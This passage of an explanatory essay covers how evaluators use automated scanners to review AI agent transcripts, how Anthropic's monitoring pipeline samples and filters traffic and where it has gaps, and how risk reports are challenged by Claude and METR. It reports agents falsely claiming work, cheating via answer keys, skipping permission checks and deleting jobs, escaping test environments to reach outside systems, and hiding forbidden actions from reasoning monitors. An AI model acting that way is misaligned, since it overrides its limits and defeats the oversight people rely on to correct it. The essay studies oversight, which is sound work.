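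*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), introduces a method for building automated scanners. CAISI had used such tools to find cases where models cheated in its own evaluations, and it contributed what it learned to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other evaluators. The joint paper describes a process that starts with preparing the log data and then alternates between designing a scanner and validating it. Some of its case studies use Inspect Scout, an open-source framework for analysing transcripts that AISI built with Meridian Labs.

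In the running example, preparing the data would mean converting all the transcripts to one format and attaching each subagent's transcript to the orchestrator's. Otherwise a scanner might report that nobody had checked for duplicates when a subagent had.

The researcher then needs a question narrow enough for two people to answer the same way. "Did the agent behave badly?" is too vague. "Does the report claim a check that no tool call carried out?" is better, but she still has to decide how to count borderline cases, such as a check that started and crashed. Having the scanner cite the messages behind its verdict also helps, because a person can then confirm it in a minute or two.

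To validate the scanner, she and a colleague separately label a set of transcripts, settle their disagreements and compare their labels with the scanner's. They then revise the scanner's question or instructions to correct its mistakes. After several rounds, the scanner will be more accurate on those transcripts than on new ones, for the same reason that the best of twenty checkpoints looks better than it is. She should therefore set aside some labelled transcripts for a final test.

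That test needs enough bad runs. If the scanner finds 16 of 20, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Random transcripts may contain very few bad runs, so she may have to add known cases or invent some. A scanner may do better on invented cases than on real ones, though, because people tend to make invented faults obvious.

Scanners also have to be validated again when the agents change. A scanner that learned to recognise one model's excuses may miss the next model's, and a scanner that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same problems the agents miss.

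### What a flag is worth

Two rates describe a scanner's performance. Recall is the share of bad runs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good runs it flags. Suppose a scanner with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 runs, 100 of which are bad.

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

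The researcher reads 125 runs instead of 1,000, and 64% of those 125 are bad. The scanner misses 20 other bad runs. These rates are close to those that Wang and colleagues measured for their tampering auditor.

The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on how common bad runs are. If 10 of the 1,000 runs are bad, the same scanner flags 8 of them and about 50 good ones, so roughly six in seven flags are false alarms. If one run in 1,000 is bad, more than 98% of its flags are false alarms. People who keep opening harmless transcripts may stop reading them carefully.

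The 20 missed runs are harder to deal with because nothing draws attention to them. In a real review, the researcher wouldn't know how many there were. If she read only the flagged runs, she could correct the scanner's false alarms but wouldn't find the bad runs it missed. She can estimate their number by also reading a random sample of the 875 runs the scanner passed. About 2.3% of those are bad, so she would have to read about 120 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

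Scanners can perform very differently in studies of automated research. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reportedly caught about 80% of the breaches by two such systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, from the systems' traces. That matches the recall in the example, but how much reading a scanner saves also depends on its false-alarm rate. If that rate were 20% instead of 5%, the scanner above would flag 180 good runs along with the 80 bad ones.

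The inspector in ResearchGym, a benchmark for research agents, made no false accusations but missed many cases. Suppose a similar inspector had a recall of 40%. It would correctly flag 40 of the 1,000 runs and miss 60 bad runs among the other 960. The researcher could act on its flags with little further checking. But 6.3% of the runs it passed would still be bad, compared with 10% of all runs, so a pass would be only weak evidence that a run was good.

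The inspector's caution makes sense if a flag automatically disqualifies a result, because a false alarm would then throw out a valid one. If a flag only sends a transcript to a person, the team can accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

### How Anthropic divides the reading

At a large developer, even a good scanner flags more than people can read. Anthropic's report describes two monitors that read stored internal traffic, one running Claude Opus 4.6 and the other Claude Opus 4.8. The table follows Mowshowitz's summary and the one in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the security blog rud.is.

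| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | Reply only | All |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding harnesses | Prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% |
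| All other traffic | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. Other software then filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, leaving about 50 cases a week for people to read.

Sampling at a low rate is more likely to miss misbehaviour that takes only a few requests. If the software samples individual requests at 0.2%, the chance that it picks up at least one request from a harmful act is 0.2% for an act that takes one request, about 18% for 100 requests and about 86% for 1,000. The sampled request also has to look suspicious on its own. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

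Mowshowitz reports that the filtering stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also threw out most of the true ones. In a million runs with 100 bad ones, the scanner from the example above would flag 80 bad runs and about 50,000 good ones, which is far too many for people to read. If the filter removes all but one in 185 of the false alarms and loses half of the true ones, people receive about 310 runs, of which 40 are bad. The filter makes the review feasible, but 60 of the 100 bad runs never reach the reviewers.

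It may be acceptable for the filter to lose some cases at random, because an agent that misbehaves repeatedly will eventually be caught. Mowshowitz worries that the losses follow a pattern. If the filter always discards a certain kind of case as a common false alarm, reviewers will never see that kind, however often it happens. He makes the same objection to Anthropic's decision not to monitor steps that involve no tool call, and proposes giving every output a small random chance of inspection.

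Anthropic had an outside tester, a METR staff member, attack the pipeline for three weeks in February and March to look for such gaps. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed only some of them. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, but that is limited reassurance because the company says the system still has simple ways to switch monitoring off.

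### Runs that no scanner reads

A scanner's recall applies only to the transcripts it receives. In another case from Anthropic's report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started subagents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that could confirm this.

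The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping the permission checks. A reviewer can find jobs whose transcripts were not reviewed by comparing the list of reviewed transcripts with the scheduler's list of jobs.

A scanner can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off Anthropic's filters for biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The same setting turned off logging of the filters' alerts, so to anyone reading those alerts, the outage would have looked like a period with no dangerous requests.

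The essay on the notebook case suggests feeding the system a known violation from time to time to confirm that the alarm goes off. In the running example, the researcher could add a transcript with a false claim of finished work to each week's batch. If the scanner doesn't flag it, she should find out why before relying on that week's other results. One planted transcript is enough to show whether the scanner is running, but not to measure its recall.

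Scanners that read an agent's reasoning can catch a planned shortcut only if the reasoning reveals it, and training can make that less likely. Anthropic found that it had accidentally shown its graders the reasoning in some training episodes, including 5.1% of those for Claude Mythos Preview, so training may have rewarded reasoning that looked good. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring. The model was better than others at hiding forbidden actions in tests where a monitor could read its reasoning.

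The same thing can happen if a team deliberately trains a model on its scanner's verdicts, because the model may learn to avoid the flags instead of the behaviour. When Anthropic built a new classifier for its training environments this summer, it modified the design to avoid giving the model a reason to evade the classifier. A scanner that compares the report with the tool calls is less prone to this problem than one that looks for suspicious thoughts.

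### Reading old transcripts again

An organisation that stores transcripts can later check them for problems it did not think to look for at the time. After Anthropic discovered that the contractors' filters had been off, it had Claude Sonnet 5 review the conversations, about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. People read the 62 and a sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

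The scan was worthwhile because no team could have read 133 million exchanges. How reassuring the result is depends on the scanner's recall for this kind of conversation, which reviewers can't measure by reading flagged cases. A modest random sample of the unflagged exchanges wouldn't be enough either. If people read 3,000 of them and found no misuse, the rate would probably be below 0.1%, but 0.1% of 133 million is 133,000 exchanges. For rare and serious misuse, testing the scanner on known examples is more informative than random sampling.

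Anthropic found its cybersecurity incidents in the same way. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluation transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

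In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that the earliest of these incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The transcripts had been available throughout, but the review that searched them for such incidents began only on 23 July, prompted by another company's accident. The office complained that nothing in the response it received suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

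After that search, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed in September. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its intended target, tried eight times to leave the task and then attacked a stranger's machine, apparently believing the machine was part of the exercise. A team that finds three cases in old logs should therefore treat three as a minimum and keep the transcripts so it can search them again.

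### When the review decides the score

So far, review has served to find faults after a result exists. In some evaluations the result itself depends on the review. Suppose the researcher reads the transcripts of the final test and finds that the new checkpoint, which could use tools, got 40 of its 270 correct answers by opening a file with the answer key. She can report three different scores:

- 54% (270 of 500), if she counts those 40 answers as correct;
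- 46% (230 of 500), if she counts them as wrong;
- 50% (230 of 460), if she leaves those questions out.

Depending on her choice, fine-tuning improved the model, made it worse or changed nothing.

METR had to make the same choice in June 2026, when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it counted them a third way.

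The spread is much wider than in the running example because of how METR calculates the horizon. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A few changed verdicts on the longest tasks can shift the horizon a lot, especially when there are few of those tasks.

None of the three ways of counting is right for every purpose. A company that wants to know how often it would get usable work should count cheating as failure. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so that count can understate the model's capability, which matters when assessing how dangerous it could be. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids assuming either success or failure, but if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, the remaining tasks are easier and the result is too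 high.

The scanner's mistakes also change the score. If it catches only 32 of the 40 cheated answers, the researcher's strict score is 47.6% instead of 46%. A false alarm lowers the score by marking an honest answer as wrong. The evaluation's owner should therefore write down what counts as cheating before seeing the scores, have people check the flagged runs that affect the result most, and publish the score under each way of counting, along with the number of runs involved.

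## Safety and capability reports that rest on agents' work

Once the head of the team has accepted the 54%, colleagues may use it in documents about the model as a whole. Anthropic publishes two main kinds of these documents, a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months. In the risk report, the company explains how likely it thinks its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and why.

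Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. The board normally receives the report after they have approved it. All of these people rely on the report and are unlikely to open the results files behind it.

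### How a result becomes a sentence

Suppose the organisation requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 55% or more on the researcher's benchmark. The table shows her result at each stage from the log to the risk report.

| Document | The result as it appears there | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's log | Four attempts: one crashed, the others got 252, 256 and 270 of 500 right | Nothing yet |
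| Agent's report | Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 50% to 54% | The crash and the two lower scores |
| Team's summary | The model scores 54% | The baseline, and the fact that an agent did the training |
| System card | 54%, in a table of forty benchmarks | The number of questions, who ran the test and which version of the script they used |
| Risk report | The model is below the threshold for stronger safeguards | How far below |

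The last line is worded more firmly than the evidence supports. With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 54% is about 49.6% to 58.4%. A model with a true accuracy of 56%, which is over the threshold, would score 54% or less about one time in five.

Each writer had a good reason to shorten the text, since no chief executive can read forty logs. But a writer can still copy a few short details from one document to the next: the log's entry number, the number of attempts, the confidence interval, and whether a person or an agent produced the figure.

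Anthropic's published corrections show that such documents sometimes contain errors of detail. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the section it summarised gave "very low". The card also described a change to one benchmark's grading that had not yet been applied in the runs behind the published scores. Many papers in *Into the Unknown* failed because of the same kind of mismatch between text and experiment.

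The day after releasing the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model, Opus 4.6. It also renamed its internal version of a capability index so that readers would not confuse it with the public leaderboard. Anthropic replaced incorrect coding test numbers in the Claude Opus 4 card after the correct ones had already appeared in an addendum for a later model, so the two documents gave different numbers for a while.

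These are small errors, and a company that lists its corrections deserves some credit. The entries don't record whether a person or an agent made the mistake. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) condenses the cards further, into short tables for general readers.

### An automation index rated by the company's own models

Anthropic argued in June that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. That is probably right, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. One such measurement, in which Anthropic's own models did the rating, put the share of research work that Claude "leads" at 26%.

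More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, so the result depends mostly on where the rater draws the line between AL3 (close direction) and AL4 (a high-level prompt). Suppose the rater wrongly promotes one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4 and makes no other mistakes. If 90% of the work is at one of these two levels, then

measured AL4 share = true share + 0.1 × (90% − true share)

and a measured 26% corresponds to a true share of about 19%.

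If half of the work had already been at AL3 by February, the same rater would have reported at least 5%, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. A rater that always rates somewhat too high therefore can't explain most of the increase. An error that grew between February and August is harder to rule out. If agents now write more of the company's internal records, their overclaims could lead the rater to overestimate how independent they are.

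Anthropic could test this by asking the people who supervised the work to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a 26% share is about three points, which is just small enough to tell 26% from 19%.

Even a perfectly rated index would not show whether the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy has been reached. The threshold is reached if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The index measures the share of work that Claude leads, which is a different quantity from either. That share could rise without progress speeding up, for example if the agents are waiting for computing power. Progress could also double in speed while people still direct every project. The index is best treated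 as a sign of where to look for acceleration.

### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic also had a model check a whole risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It then asked the model whether the draft of the August 2026 report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew, or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes.

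Claude first pointed out its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the text candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports";
- a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data;
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

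Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time.

The second criticism affects the report's argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) outlines that argument, and one step is the claim that training has probably not fitted the models to their alignment tests. The leaks weaken that claim. Mowshowitz shares this concern and thinks the report dismisses it too easily.

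These criticisms are more useful than the praise because people can check them. Anthropic's staff can look up whether evaluations leaked into the training data without trusting the reviewer. The praise is only as reliable as Mythos 5's search and honesty, and Mythos 5 is one of the two models whose risk the report assesses. Many of the report's claims rest on Anthropic not having observed certain kinds of misbehaviour, which is reassuring only if the models probably can't undermine oversight in secret. If that assumption is wrong, a favourable review from Mythos 5 is no evidence.

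Honest mistakes are the more ordinary worry. A model can read a long report in 24 minutes, but it could hardly search a company's records in that time. To judge how thorough the review was, a reader would need a list of the files the model received, like the one in OverclaimBench.

The review's great advantage was its access, which let Claude report that the decision to raise the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low" was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Someone who saw only the rating would not learn of this disagreement.

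### METR's review of the February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field was very low. METR's external review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It also argued that such automation would show up early in AI research, so other kinds of research were safe for now too. The model had already reached the top of most of the tests for the first claim, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to support it.

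The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objects in its summary of the original review that Anthropic counted this missing answer as a negative one. After the follow-up,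 15 people in fact put the chance below 50%, and one did not answer.

METR treats the follow-up as a minor issue and found no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the choice of whom to contact could still bias the result. If some employees misread the question and answered too high while others misread it and answered too low, contacting only the first group corrects the high answers and leaves the low ones in place.

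The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Its title referred to ASL-4, the safety level in question, and the table with the main question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Because of its randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

Two of METR's objections would stand even if the survey were perfect. The first is that Anthropic gave no explicit argument that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before fields such as biology. The second is that AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing researchers, for example if agents did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. That arrangement would be at AL4 on the automation index, one level below full automation.

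METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use came only after the release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model. Without outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and probably could not have agreed fully.

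### What METR could see

METR's team had more information than readers of the public report. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for faster progress. Anthropic also sent examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes, through a shared Slack channel and other correspondence. From an earlier review, METR had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a public document and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that this material made the risk look lower, but not enough on its own.

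METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the survey, the monitoring results and its internal test suites from the public. It also did not review the sections on biological and chemical weapons or investigate the comparison between AI research and other fields in depth, because it lacked the expertise.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could also redact sensitive information from METR's review, and because the process was still a pilot, it could veto the whole review. It made no redactions and allowed a critical review to be published. METR wants to allow only redactions in future. While the veto exists, readers can't tell from published reviews alone whether Anthropic would block one it disliked, though METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way.

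Reviewers of a written argument can also miss what its writers left out. The February report did not consider the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models, and the biological-weapons filters there were off at the time. Neither a better survey nor a closer reading of the section on automated research would have revealed this. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

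### Effective challenge

A report like this needs the kind of criticism that banks call "effective challenge". Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and a wrong model can lose them a lot of money. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on this risk. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, which means that objective, informed people critically analyse a model, identify its limits and assumptions, and get it changed where necessary.

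The 2011 guidance named three conditions for this: incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the people who built the model. They need enough technical knowledge to find its faults, and the authority and senior managers' backing to make sure somebody acts on what they find.

Claude's review of the August report only partly meets these conditions. Claude had excellent access and was evidently competent enough to find real faults. Its incentives are hard to assess because Anthropic trained it and the report was partly about it. It had very little influence over the text, since Anthropic accepted its criticisms but published without fully addressing them. A bank examiner would probably say that the review was useful input, but that someone else still had to challenge the report.

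METR has stronger incentives to be candid because its reputation depends on its judgment. It is competent in the field it reviewed and open about the limits of its expertise. METR did have influence, but it came late. It expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey, and removed that objection from an updated version of its review. METR began its official review on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April, when the model had been in public use for months.

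In the running example, the verifier already has access to the files and is separate from the builder. To make the challenge effective, the head of the team could agree not to change the baseline until somebody has answered each of the verifier's findings in writing. She could overrule a finding, but the log would record her reasons.

### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic has published outside criticism before. It released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and an independent review by METR. Under the fuller procedure in its current policy, an outside reviewer would receive a copy with nothing removed except for legal reasons, and Anthropic would ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic's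 conduct.

However, the policy requires this review only if Anthropic concludes that the model in the report has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions are so extensive that outsiders can't judge the report's conclusions. The first condition is somewhat circular, because an organisation whose own measurements are too low can also wrongly conclude that it doesn't need an outside check. In February, the company's evidence that it had not crossed a threshold of this kind was the survey that METR found inadequate.

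Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes. The Trust is made up of trustees who help choose the company's board. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. It did not request a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

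The policy separately commits Anthropic to a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its own procedures. The review would cover, for example, whether a report came out on time and went to the right people, but not whether its conclusions are correct.

All of these duties are voluntary. Anthropic argues in the policy that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough. National regulation could achieve this, and until then auditors and standards bodies could do some of it by agreement with the companies.

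The policy also anticipates that agents may do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment once models can automate research on a large scale. For that stage, it recommends very high standards of evidence and a careful analysis of whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence. But a muddled results file can make a risk report wrong well before then, and the same checks would help to find it.

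Influence is still the weakest of the three conditions. At the end of August, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents in which its models reached real computer systems during tests. The Office of Rep. Casar then asked the company whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs from those tests, and whether it would delay comparable training runs or releases until METR finished. If those runs or releases go ahead before then, METR's findings can affect only later decisions.
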